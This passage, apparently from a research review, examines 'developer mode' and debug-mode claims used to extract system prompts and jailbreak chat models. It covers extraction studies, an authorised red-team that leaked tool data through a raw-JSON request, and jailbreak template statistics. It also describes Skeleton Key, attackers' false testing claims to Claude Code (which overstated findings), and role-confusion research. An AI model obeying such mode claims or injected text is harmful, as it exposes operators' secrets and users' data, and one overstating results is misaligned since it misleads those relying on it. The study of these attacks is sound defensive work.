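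The headline success rate of 100 per cent is much weaker than it sounds, because for most of the models the researchers had no real system prompt to compare with the answers. Instead, they counted an extraction as successful if answers from repeated attempts and from different techniques had an average similarity of at least 0.7. All 41 models passed at that threshold, but only 73.2 per cent would have passed at 0.80 and 46.3 per cent at 0.85.

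By their own grading, only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave verbatim text. Another 29 per cent gave detailed descriptions with specific rules, and the remaining 68 per cent gave a basic identity and generic guidelines. A model can describe such guidelines from its training without having a system prompt, and a request sent through an API doesn't necessarily include one.

Zheng and colleagues' example of their method has the same problem. Two answers state that an assistant comes from a certain company, tries to be helpful and honest, and declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which the researchers treat as a successful extraction with high confidence. But two general descriptions of almost any commercial assistant would also be very similar.

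Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six never named the right one in repeated tests. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the technique. Role-play, the category that includes the debug-mode example, produced the false answer that OpenAI had developed Step3. The model's average consistency was still 0.770, high enough to count as a success, so the similarity score can evidently remain high when answers disagree about a basic fact.

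GPT-5.2-codex was harder to question. The agent needed 11 turns in one conversation, starting with talk about research and ending with a request for a complete set of guidelines as a fictional template. Zheng and colleagues thought the result reflected the real system prompt. It may have, but asking for fiction makes a model more likely to invent text, and they had no published prompt to compare it with.

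Their comparisons with known text are more convincing. Grok 4.1 Fast's answer scored 0.89 against xAI's published prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its main agent's system prompt in response to a direct request, then helped extract its subagents' prompts. The version they obtained for one subagent scored 0.94 against text that other people had recovered from the program's files, and included the same rule against changing files. The open-source coding assistants Gemini CLI and Codex CLI scored 0.872 and 0.671 respectively. Recent systems can therefore disclose real hidden instructions, though the accuracy varies considerably.

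The study doesn't isolate the effect of claiming a debug mode. By the researchers' count, 33 of the 41 models responded to a single request to reflect on their own guidelines, which needed no claim of special access. The other eight required longer conversations. When a request appealed to official compliance standards, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out the pressure but still described its general principles. Fixed collections of extraction prompts were less effective on better-defended models. In a controlled comparison, one such collection scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.701 on GPT-4o, while the adaptive agent scored 0.752 and 0.727.

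### A support assistant that kept its system prompt

An assistant can protect its system prompt and still reveal other hidden context. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised attack by the security company Quarkslab on a customer's support assistant that was not yet in public use. The assistant used several agents, with a router to choose between them, and could call tools and search internal documents. The testers made more than 200 attempts.

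The first 129 attempts failed. The testers mixed questions about the assistant into legitimate requests, disguised their wording, assumed roles and tried several established tricks for extracting prompts. They also inserted false tool results and wrote fake debug traces, which imitate the records software produces while a programmer looks for a fault. All these attempts asked the assistant to disclose something about itself, and it refused or gave nothing away.

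The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and began specifying the format of its answer. The first try failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak. They asked an ordinary customer's question and required the answer in raw JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. The answer contained material that the assistant would normally have turned into prose. They never obtained the system prompt, but further attempts produced tool calls and the values passed to them, the names of the agents, the output of a safety classifier, and documents the assistant had retrieved, with their labels. Some of these documents were internal procedures for support staff.

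According to El Yadini, the instruction protecting the assistant applied to the question and not to the answer's contents. A question about a customer's insurance claim was acceptable, and the assistant had to fetch data to answer it. The format request then changed how much of that data reached the user. Format tricks aimed at the system prompt had failed earlier, so asking for JSON wasn't enough without a question the assistant would normally answer.

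The testers repeated promising requests in fresh sessions until they worked reliably, which makes it less likely that the model simply invented the output. To protect the customer, El Yadini published a reconstruction with a fictional health insurer, four invented internal procedures and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini as the model. Quarkslab didn't know which model the real assistant used. In the reconstruction, the server passes the model's output to the user without checking it. El Yadini notes that this lab is simpler than the real target and demonstrates the mechanism, not the engagement's success rates. The 129 failures come from the real assistant, but results from one assistant aren't enough to estimate how often fake debug traces fail elsewhere.

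### Personal data and hidden reasoning

People have also used claimed modes to seek personal details that a model may have memorised from its training data, such as names and email addresses. Any such details are stored in the model's weights rather than in the hidden context. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023) describes attempts to get them for named people. Direct requests generally failed, but a prompt that gave ChatGPT a "Developer Mode" role sometimes produced private information.

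When the March 2023 version of ChatGPT still refused some of these prompts, the researchers split the attack into several steps. They added a message, written as if it came from ChatGPT, acknowledging that the jailbreak was active. They then asked for the personal information and encouraged the model to guess if it was unsure. These are unlock requests, so the reasons a system prompt is easy to copy don't apply.

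Encouraging a guess also makes the answer harder to trust. Many organisations build email addresses from an employee's first and last names, so a model could produce a correct address without having memorised it, or a convincing one that doesn't exist. Getting the same address on several attempts wouldn't show that it was real or memorised, since the model could be guessing from the same naming pattern each time. To find out whether the address was real, a tester would have to compare it with the person's actual details.

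A reasoning model often writes hidden intermediate steps before its final answer, and a user who claims to be debugging it might demand a log of them. The model may copy some of the reasoning it can still read, or it may write a new explanation that fits the answer it already gave. A numbered log with timestamps would look equally authentic in both cases.

Comparing outputs from fresh sessions works for checking a system prompt because the application sends the same text each time. But the model generates new reasoning for every answer, so invented logs that share a standard structure may look more alike than real ones. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested requests for hidden reasoning. Checking a supposed log would require the reasoning that the provider's software recorded for that answer. Some providers give builders only a summary, which could expose a contradiction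 but couldn't confirm the exact wording.

### What a leak gives away

If a system prompt contains no secrets, a leak usually does limited damage. The leak of Bing Chat's rules embarrassed Microsoft, particularly the rule that told the chatbot to hide its code name, but it didn't give anyone access to users' accounts. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so extracting it gives an outsider almost nothing new. A company whose product is mainly a widely available model and a carefully written prompt has more to lose, because a competitor could copy the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that an extracted prompt could also help identify the model behind a service. They gave the prompt to six candidate models, compared their answers with the service's, and picked the right model for 71.7 per cent of 60 test services.

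A leaked prompt that looks harmless may still help an attacker plan. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that permits more detailed answers in an educational context. An attacker who has read the rule knows what context to invent. The researchers describe prompt extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, which is plausible, but they didn't use the recovered prompts to carry out such attacks, so their work doesn't measure how much a leaked prompt improves an attacker's chances. Confabulated output can also cause trouble if an attacker wastes time on rules that don't exist or a journalist attributes an invented policy to a company.

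The consequences are more serious when the prompt contains a password, a private discount code or the debug phrase the furniture shop's web team set up. Zheng and colleagues initially planted keys and access tokens in their test prompts, but dropped them because they were impractical to extract and rarely appeared in real products. A rough paraphrase won't reveal a working key, since one wrong character makes it useless. It may reveal a forthcoming sale, and perhaps a usable debug phrase if the model accepts near misses. *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, a guide from the security company Praetorian, advises builders to assume that attackers will target system prompts and to keep sensitive information and logic out of them.

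Moving secrets out of the system prompt doesn't protect data the assistant can fetch. In the Quarkslab exercise, testers obtained internal procedures through retrieved documents while the system prompt stayed hidden. If the furniture shop's assistant can look up only the logged-in customer's orders, a leak of raw tool results will show that customer only data about their own orders. If it can look up every order, the same leak could expose other customers' names and addresses.

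## How often have developer-mode prompts lifted a model's restrictions?

In early 2023, developer-mode prompts got forbidden answers out of ChatGPT most of the time. By November, OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3.5 refused most attempts with the same prompts, and it rejected some of them even when the question was harmless. There doesn't seem to be a published success rate for these prompts on models released in 2025 or 2026. The early rates should also be read cautiously, because researchers often counted an answer as a success without checking whether it was correct or useful.

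### How the template spread

People making unlock requests in 2023 could copy a *template*, a fixed jailbreak text with a slot for the user's question. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, based mainly on tags that users had attached.

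Many of these prompts were edited copies of one another. To group them, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran an algorithm that finds tightly linked groups. It found 131 groups, which the researchers call communities. Only 11 of them had nine or more prompts.

The leading keywords in one of the 11 communities, which Shen and colleagues named "Advanced", were all variations on "developer mode". The community's first prompt appeared on 8 February 2023, the day the student Kevin Liu extracted Bing Chat's system prompt. Its last appeared 280 days later, on 15 November, making it the longest-lived of the large communities. Forty accounts posted versions of the template, which averaged 934 tokens. Jailbreak prompts overall averaged 555 tokens, and those in the community built around the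 original DAN text averaged 426.

Jailbreak templates usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One of the websites, Jailbreak Chat, let visitors vote on how well a prompt worked. Liu and colleagues took their 78 prompts from it, including the two-sentence developer-mode prompt. Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and from September other websites, such as FlowGPT, supplied about three-quarters of the new jailbreak prompts.

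Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 prompts over 250 days, adapting them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Results for DAN suggest why people kept revising the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, while version 9.0, from early March 2023, succeeded in all 200 attempts. The researchers thought OpenAI had begun to block the older versions.

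A success rate for the long developer-mode template measures the combined effect of all its instructions, not just the claim that a mode exists. Shen and colleagues printed the version that most resembled the rest of its community. It cancels earlier instructions and gives the mode an invented history, with the claim that the model's training data end too early to include it. It then asks for two answers to every question, one ordinary and one "in the mode", and lists what the mode permits. It also includes a threat to disable the model if it doesn't comply, an assurance that the exercise is only benchmarking, and an order to make up any answer the model doesn't have.

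### The first tests on ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They paired every question with each of their 78 prompts and sent each pair five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They then judged the answers by hand.

Prompts that invoked a sudo mode got forbidden content in 85.0 per cent of attempts, and prompts that simulated a jailbreak did so in 93.5 per cent. Each figure comes from 400 attempts using only two prompts, each sent five times with each of 40 questions. On two of the questions, the reported averages are possible only if one sudo prompt worked all five times and the other never worked.

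The sudo figure may not be the right one for developer mode. In a revised version of the study, the researchers classified their two-sentence developer-mode prompt under "superior model" rather than sudo, the category whose name is most like a debug mode. The "superior model" pattern has ten prompts and a success rate of 93.3 per cent, but the researchers don't give a separate rate for the developer-mode prompt.

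All these rates include questions about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, which OpenAI prohibited but didn't restrict in practice. GPT-4 answered every question about them without a jailbreak. Without these two subjects, the rate falls to 80.0 per cent for sudo mode, 91.3 per cent for simulated jailbreaking and 91.1 per cent for superior model.

The jailbreak prompts still made a large difference in the six categories that GPT-4 did restrict. It gave forbidden content in 8 of 150 attempts (about 5 per cent) with a plain question, and in about 66 per cent of attempts with one of the 78 prompts added.

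Liu and colleagues also mixed up the two models. They report an average jailbreak rate of 87.2 per cent for GPT-4, but their counts of successful attempts give 74.6 per cent for GPT-4 and 87.2 per cent for GPT-3.5. Their rates for individual patterns are probably for GPT-3.5 too. The number of attempts behind those rates matches tests on one model rather than two, and the character role-play prompts alone succeeded 12,236 times, more than the 11,638 successes for all 78 prompts on GPT-4. The 85 per cent rate for sudo mode therefore probably describes two prompts tested on GPT-3.5 in spring 2023.

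### Lower rates on the June 2023 models

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2024), the revised version by Liu, Deng and colleagues, covers 62,400 queries to two versions of each model. On the June 2023 versions, the 78 prompts succeeded in 53.08 per cent of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 30.20 per cent on GPT-4.

The success rates of prompts that claimed special privileges fell more than most. Simulated jailbreaking had been the most successful of the ten patterns in the first version of the study. On the June version of GPT-4, it was the least successful, with sudo mode close to it.

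| Pattern | Prompts | First study, all eight categories | First study, six restricted categories | June 2023 GPT-3.5, all categories | June 2023 GPT-4, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudo mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 48.5% | 21% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% | 50% | 19% |
| Superior model, including developer mode | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 50–54% | 21–32% |

The ranges for the superior-model pattern are inferred from its place in the researchers' rankings, between patterns whose rates they state.

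Even the 21 per cent for sudo mode on GPT-4 probably overstates how often the prompt lifted restrictions, because both June models always answered plain questions about government decisions. If they also answered all of these questions when a sudo prompt was added, the average for the other seven categories was about 10 per cent.

Prompts that presented the question as a scientific experiment held up better, with success rates of 82 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 32 per cent on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had become able to detect an open demand for more access, while a research pretext made the same demand less obvious. This is plausible, but only two prompts used the experiment pattern, so a peculiarity of either could have produced much of the difference.

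### The best prompt in the developer-mode community

Shen and colleagues ran a larger test on six models. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 large communities: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 prohibited subjects, and the researchers checked that the questions were relevant. They put every question to each model five times with each prompt, for 107,250 attempts per model.

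The study reported an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtained the forbidden answer according to its own test. The best prompt in the developer-mode community reached 0.994 on GPT-3.5 and 0.989 on GPT-4, both in their March 2023 versions. Although written for ChatGPT, the prompt also reached 0.910 on Google's PaLM 2 and between 0.864 and 0.897 on three open models.

These are the highest scores in the community, so they don't represent a typical developer-mode prompt. The average across all 55 prompts on GPT-3.5 was 0.685. Each prompt had 1,950 attempts on each model, so chance probably doesn't explain the top scores. But someone who copied a version at random from Reddit could have done considerably worse.

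As in Liu and colleagues' study, the models answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of them with no template, including 96.7 per cent of those about political lobbying and 80 per cent of those asking for financial advice. Dolly, one of the open models, answered 85.7 per cent of the questions without one, so the best developer-mode prompt added only four percentage points to its rate.

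The templates had a much larger effect on subjects that the models did restrict. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 per cent of plain questions about illegal activity. With a template from one of the 11 communities, it answered an average of 51.7 per cent, and at least one prompt succeeded every time.

A template could also make a model less likely to comply. For lobbying questions, the average rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 96.7 per cent without a template to 89.6 per cent with one. In one example, the model declined to write campaign emails under a sexual role-play template because they were unrelated to the character's purpose.

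None of these results separates the effect of the claimed mode from that of the rest of the prompt. The closest experiment, in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), changed one of the most successful jailbreaks in the paper's collection part by part. The prompt told the model to play an amoral character. Renaming the character made little difference, but removing either the descriptions of its immorality or the orders never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. If developer-mode templates work the same way, the name of the mode may matter less than the permissions and prohibitions that come with it. Running a template with and without the claim would test this, but no such test seems to have been published.

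### The template stops working

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average of 55 prompts | Best of 55 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

The average had barely changed by June but fell sharply in November, when 39 of the 55 prompts dropped below 0.1. These included the prompts that had worked best on the earlier versions.

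The June result is hard to reconcile with that of Liu and colleagues, who found a marked drop on a version of GPT-3.5 with the same date. The two groups used different questions, prompts and judges, and neither group explains why their results differ. Both found that the templates eventually became much less effective.

GPT-3.5 answered plain questions about as often in November as in March, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have achieved this by making the model stricter about the subjects themselves. By November, a user who added one of these templates was, on average, about a quarter as likely to get an answer as a user who just asked the question.

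The researchers then tried the disabled templates with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and GPT-3.5 still refused. The model, or software around it, must therefore have been reacting to the template. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. Their test can't show whether it was a separate filter or a result of further training.

Rewording the templates restored part of their effect. The researchers translated them into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or added random typing errors. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 0.103 to 0.269–0.388, and the best prompt reached 0.517–0.857. This fits the idea that the safeguard depended at least partly on familiar wording. But all those averages were below the 0.416 for a plain question, so most reworded templates remained less effective than no template.

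Prompts from smaller communities also became less effective. Shen and colleagues sampled 129 prompts from outside the 11 large groups and found that the average success rate fell from 0.644 in March to 0.162 in November. Three of the prompts still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. A provider that blocks the best-known prompts can therefore miss an obscure one that works just as well.

### Were the answers any use?

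A model that doesn't refuse an unlock request can still fail to give the person a useful answer. It might agree enthusiastically and then give no specifics, or it might invent the details. The long developer-mode template makes invention more likely because it includes an instruction to make up missing information.

The early studies weren't designed to test whether the responses were accurate or would work in practice. Liu and colleagues state in the 2024 version of their paper that they checked only whether a response was coherent.

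Shen and colleagues set a higher standard in principle. If a question asked how to build a network of hijacked computers, an answer that only explained what such a network was would not count. But they had too many answers to read, so they used ChatGLM, one of the six models under test, to label whether each response answered the question. Their prompt included 15 labelled examples. On a sample of 400 answers, ChatGLM's labels matched the researchers' own 89.8 per cent of the time, and about 9 per cent of the answers it marked as successes were failures by the researchers' labels. At that error rate, the gap between 0.994 and 0.989 is meaningless, and a convincing made-up answer could easily be counted as a success.

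Yu and colleagues used human graders and got much lower figures. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts and tested them with questions that deliberately broke OpenAI's rules. Of these prompts, 218 asked the model to simulate another AI, including modes with extra privileges and AIs that behave in the opposite way or have no restrictions. Prompts in this group succeeded 27 per cent of the time across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, even though the researchers counted anything short of a refusal as a success.

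The graders also scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 0 was a refusal, 1 was a response with no real information, and 3 was a detailed response. Yu and colleagues took the highest score from five attempts at each question and averaged the results. Prompts that simulated another AI averaged 0.91. That average combines many refusals with some detailed answers, so a user could often try five times and still get little or nothing. The researchers don't report developer mode separately, so it may have done better or worse than the rest of the group.

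*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough challenge to high success rates. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's restrictions 43 per cent of the time. The published example seemed to show the model beginning to explain how to make a bomb, but when they read full responses, they found nothing usable.

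They built a test, StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden questions that have factual answers. Another language model grades each response by the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here, *refused* is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it didn't. The grader rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, and the software converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. If the model doesn't refuse, and its response is rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, those ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.5, and the response scores their average, 0.375. A method that counts only refusals would record the same response as a complete success.

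To compare grading methods, Souly and colleagues had five people rate responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak and took the median rating for each response. Searching the responses for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking. Two versions of the StrongREJECT grader overstated or understated success by only about 0.01 and 0.02 on average, and their rankings had correlations of 0.846 and 0.900 with the human ranking.

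The researchers took some of their 17 jailbreaks from websites such as Jailbreak Chat. Few of the 17 worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. To get enough harmful answers for the comparison, the researchers had to add Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained it to drop its safety training. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on which Liu and colleagues recorded a success rate of about 30 per cent. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but part of the gap may come from what each group counted as a success.

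Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks made models less capable. In two experiments, models gave significantly worse answers when questions were rewritten as the jailbreaks required. A visitor to the furniture shop who wants a rude limerick about a rival can tolerate some loss of skill, but someone who wants malware may get code that doesn't work.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) supports the concern about grading, finding that the choice of grading method can change conclusions about whether a jailbreak works. StrongREJECT and JADES both performed well on the two datasets in that comparison. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller criteria and scores each one. Both methods avoid relying on a single overall verdict, which is how ChatGLM judged the developer-mode prompts in 2023.

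The early results are still strong evidence that the templates made the models of early 2023 refuse less, because refusals are easier to recognise than useful answers. They are much weaker evidence of how much the models' answers could have helped someone do harm.

### Tests on current models

No published study seems to run the 2023 developer-mode template unchanged on models released in 2025 or 2026 and report its success rate separately. Recent work, such as Timm and colleagues' 2026 leaderboard, usually tests jailbreaks that researchers have adapted or newly written.

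The old template probably works poorly now, since GPT-3.5 was already refusing most versions of it by November 2023 and providers have had nearly three more years to train on it. This is an inference. A test to measure the success rate would also need to include harmless questions, such as 1 + 1, to distinguish models that refuse because of the template's wording from those that refuse only the forbidden request.

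A low rate for the exact template wouldn't show how well newer variants work either. Yu and colleagues had an AI assistant repeatedly revise 766 jailbreak prompts that had failed, and 729 of them then got harmful content. The targets were models from the same period as the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows how much a success rate can depend on whether the attacker is free to change the prompt.

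### False claims of research and testing

Other unlock requests used the same pretext as the developer-mode template but did not ask the model to enter a mode. Microsoft described one in June 2024 in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. The user asked the model to add to its guidelines instead of abandoning them, so that it would answer everything but attach a warning to anything offensive or harmful. In Microsoft's example, the user justified the request by claiming to be a trained researcher working in a safe setting.

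Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. It reported that most of them complied fully on the subjects it tried, including explosives and drugs. GPT-4 resisted the request in a user message but not in the system message. Microsoft didn't report how often the models complied, so its results can't be compared with the rates from 2023. The results do show that an argument about a special research setting could still change the behaviour of several leading models months after GPT-3.5 had begun refusing the old templates.

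Attackers have also used a false claim of testing in a real attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity company and carrying out defensive tests.

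The attackers didn't need to claim that Claude was in a different mode. Security companies do hire people to break into clients' systems, and much of the work looks the same whether or not the client has agreed to it. A claim of authorised testing is therefore more believable than a claim about a secret developer mode, and a model that rejected every such claim would be of little use to honest testers.

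Anthropic's account doesn't show how much the false claim about testing contributed. The attackers also divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and Claude might have carried out some of those without the claim. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

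## Why can a claimed mode change what a model does?

A claim that a chat model is in debug mode can change its answer because the model chooses each word based on all the text before it, including the claim. The claim doesn't change the provider's settings or the model's weights. Researchers have several explanations for why such text sometimes outweighs refusal training or a system prompt rule, and the best supported involve conflicts between the model's training goals, gaps in its safety training, and confusion about who wrote a piece of text. The evidence comes from whole prompt templates or from other attacks, so it doesn't establish how much the mode claim itself contributes.

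### One exchange, token by token

Suppose the visitor to the furniture shop's website sends his paragraph about diagnostics, and the assistant uses the gpt-oss format. The shop's software places the whole paragraph after the shop's instructions, in a message with the role "user" in its header. It then opens an assistant message, and the model begins to write.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer using the tokens that came before. From the last hidden state, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is

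P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the first three tokens of the reply, and the context includes the shop's instructions and the visitor's message. Since the claim is part of the context, it can affect every term. It might make the first token of a report more likely than the first token of an apology, and each later token then depends on that first one.

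The visitor's paragraph can't prove that he works for the shop, and the model has no record of the web team to check his claim against. Its most reliable clue is the user header, but the header is also just tokens, and the model had to learn in training how much weight to give them.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, list six parts of an attack text that can influence a model: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspection could detect it, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the answer. The visitor's message uses at least four of these: diagnostics as the situation, the web team as the source, the display fault as the reason, and the numbered report as the form. Different explanations may therefore apply to different parts of the same request.

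### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which safety training fails. The first, *competing objectives*, arises because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and behave safely. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with one or both of the first two goals.

Researchers demonstrated that an instruction that looks harmless can make a model less likely to refuse. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic, compliant sentence, which a refusal rarely follows in ordinary text. Another set rules that excluded the usual words of a refusal. The control for the first attack replaced the enthusiastic sentence with a simple greeting, and the control for the second reversed the rules so that they encouraged apologies and disclaimers.

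Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a plain question, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. They counted an on-topic harmful answer as a success even if it was inaccurate. Two of the methods were developer-mode templates from Jailbreak Chat. The table converts some of the published rates into counts.

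| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Developer-mode template | 17 | 25 | 0 |
| Developer-mode template with a rant | 16 | 31 | 3 |
| Compliant opening sentence | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Greeting as opening (control) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules against refusal words | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Reversed rules (control) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer required in JSON | 11 | 9 | 3 |
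| Question and answer in Base64 | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The controls support the idea of competing objectives for the two OpenAI models, because the attacks worked much better when their instructions made refusal difficult. The developer-mode templates contained similar instructions, telling the model to ignore content policies and to put a special label before its unrestricted answer.

Wei and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from the training method itself. As they describe it, the objective used for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model and a term for predicting the original training text. Safety therefore competes with other goals even during safety training. A larger model trained the same way would have the same conflict.

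Such a conflict doesn't always decide the outcome. Claude refused all 32 requests under the standard developer-mode template, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. They write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their table lists three successes for the template with a rant.

Claude didn't seem to be rejecting the developer-mode text itself, because it correctly answered a harmless question about a unicorn under both templates. It failed to answer the same question under two other role-play templates. One question is weak evidence, but the result differs from that of the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which refused even simple arithmetic inside a disabled template.

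If a bare mode claim worked as well as a full template, these instructions would not explain its effect. The claim might still compete with safety more generally, for example by making compliance seem helpful to a developer. This possibility makes the theory hard to disprove unless researchers specify in advance which instruction creates the conflict.

### Gaps in safety training

The second failure that Wei and colleagues proposed is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns many abilities from its original training text, but safety training covers a narrower range of inputs. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

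The clearest example uses Base64, a way of writing data as letters, numbers and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 11 of 32 harmful requests when both the question and the answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, and most of its other responses showed that it couldn't understand the question. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable because it could read Base64, which its safety training apparently hadn't covered.

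A developer-mode template is a less obvious case because it is in plain English. But a long message that describes a fictional software state and demands two different answers may still have been unlike the examples in early safety training. Rewording the templates partly restored their effect on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which fits this explanation, though a separate filter could produce the same pattern.

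Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation predict different results from further training. If the main problem is mismatched generalisation, where the model complies because the text is unfamiliar, training on a wide variety of false mode claims should make new ones fail too. If the model still complies with claims that closely resemble its training examples, competing objectives become the better explanation.

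Combining techniques complicates this test. Wei and colleagues tried three techniques on GPT-4, separately and together. The compliant opening succeeded 7 times out of 32, the rules against refusal words 8 times, and Base64 11 times, while all three together succeeded 18 times. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist each technique separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training did not cover the combination. A model might also reject mode claims and format tricks on their own but comply when a request contains both.

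Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their theory only indirectly, because they couldn't examine the commercial models' training or internal workings. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failures as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as not well understood.

### Confusion about who wrote the text

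A model can apply an instruction hierarchy only if it tracks where each piece of text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the models examined often relied more on the style of the text than on its role markers, which the paper calls *role confusion*.

To measure it, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. The words were the same in all five versions, so a probe had to learn what the markers did to the hidden states. For each token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe then estimated

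Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

and the corresponding probability for each other role.

The researchers next applied the probes to real conversations. In one about gardening, the probes classified gpt-oss-20b's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. The average was 83 per cent after the researchers removed all the markers, and 85 per cent when they put the entire conversation inside user markers. They also tested four open models with real users' messages placed inside tool markers. The average probability assigned to the user role stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, while the probability assigned to the tool role never exceeded 20 per cent.

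Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion could lead to harmful answers. They had another model write false reasoning that imitated the target model's style and concluded that a forbidden request was acceptable. They put this text in the user's message, where the target should have treated it as the user's words.

Six OpenAI models released in 2025 complied with at most 4 per cent of the plain requests. With the false reasoning added, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17 to 52 per cent and the other three with more than 80 per cent. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60 per cent compared with 63 per cent). But when another model rewrote the reasoning in a different style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

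Their second experiment is closer to a debug-mode request because some of the attack texts made a false claim in plain words. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise web pages in which the researchers had hidden a command to send out a private file. They surrounded the command with one of 212 short texts, some of which said that it came from the user. Those texts made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the 5 per cent that scored highest on Userness.

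Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the role the text declared. So an unsupported claim about the source of a command can affect both how a model represents the command and whether it obeys.

This finding applies most directly to indirect injection, such as a review on the furniture shop's website claiming that the assistant is under maintenance. The successful texts made a tool result resemble a user's message. The visitor typing into the chat box, however, is already a user and wants the model to treat him as a developer. Ye and colleagues describe texts that declared roles or copied message formats, but none that claimed a mode.

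In another of their tests, early text tended to register as system text in gpt-oss-20b, whatever its markers. Unmarked text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a real system prompt inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5 per cent. The visitor's claim comes after the shop's instructions, so it probably wouldn't pass for a system prompt.

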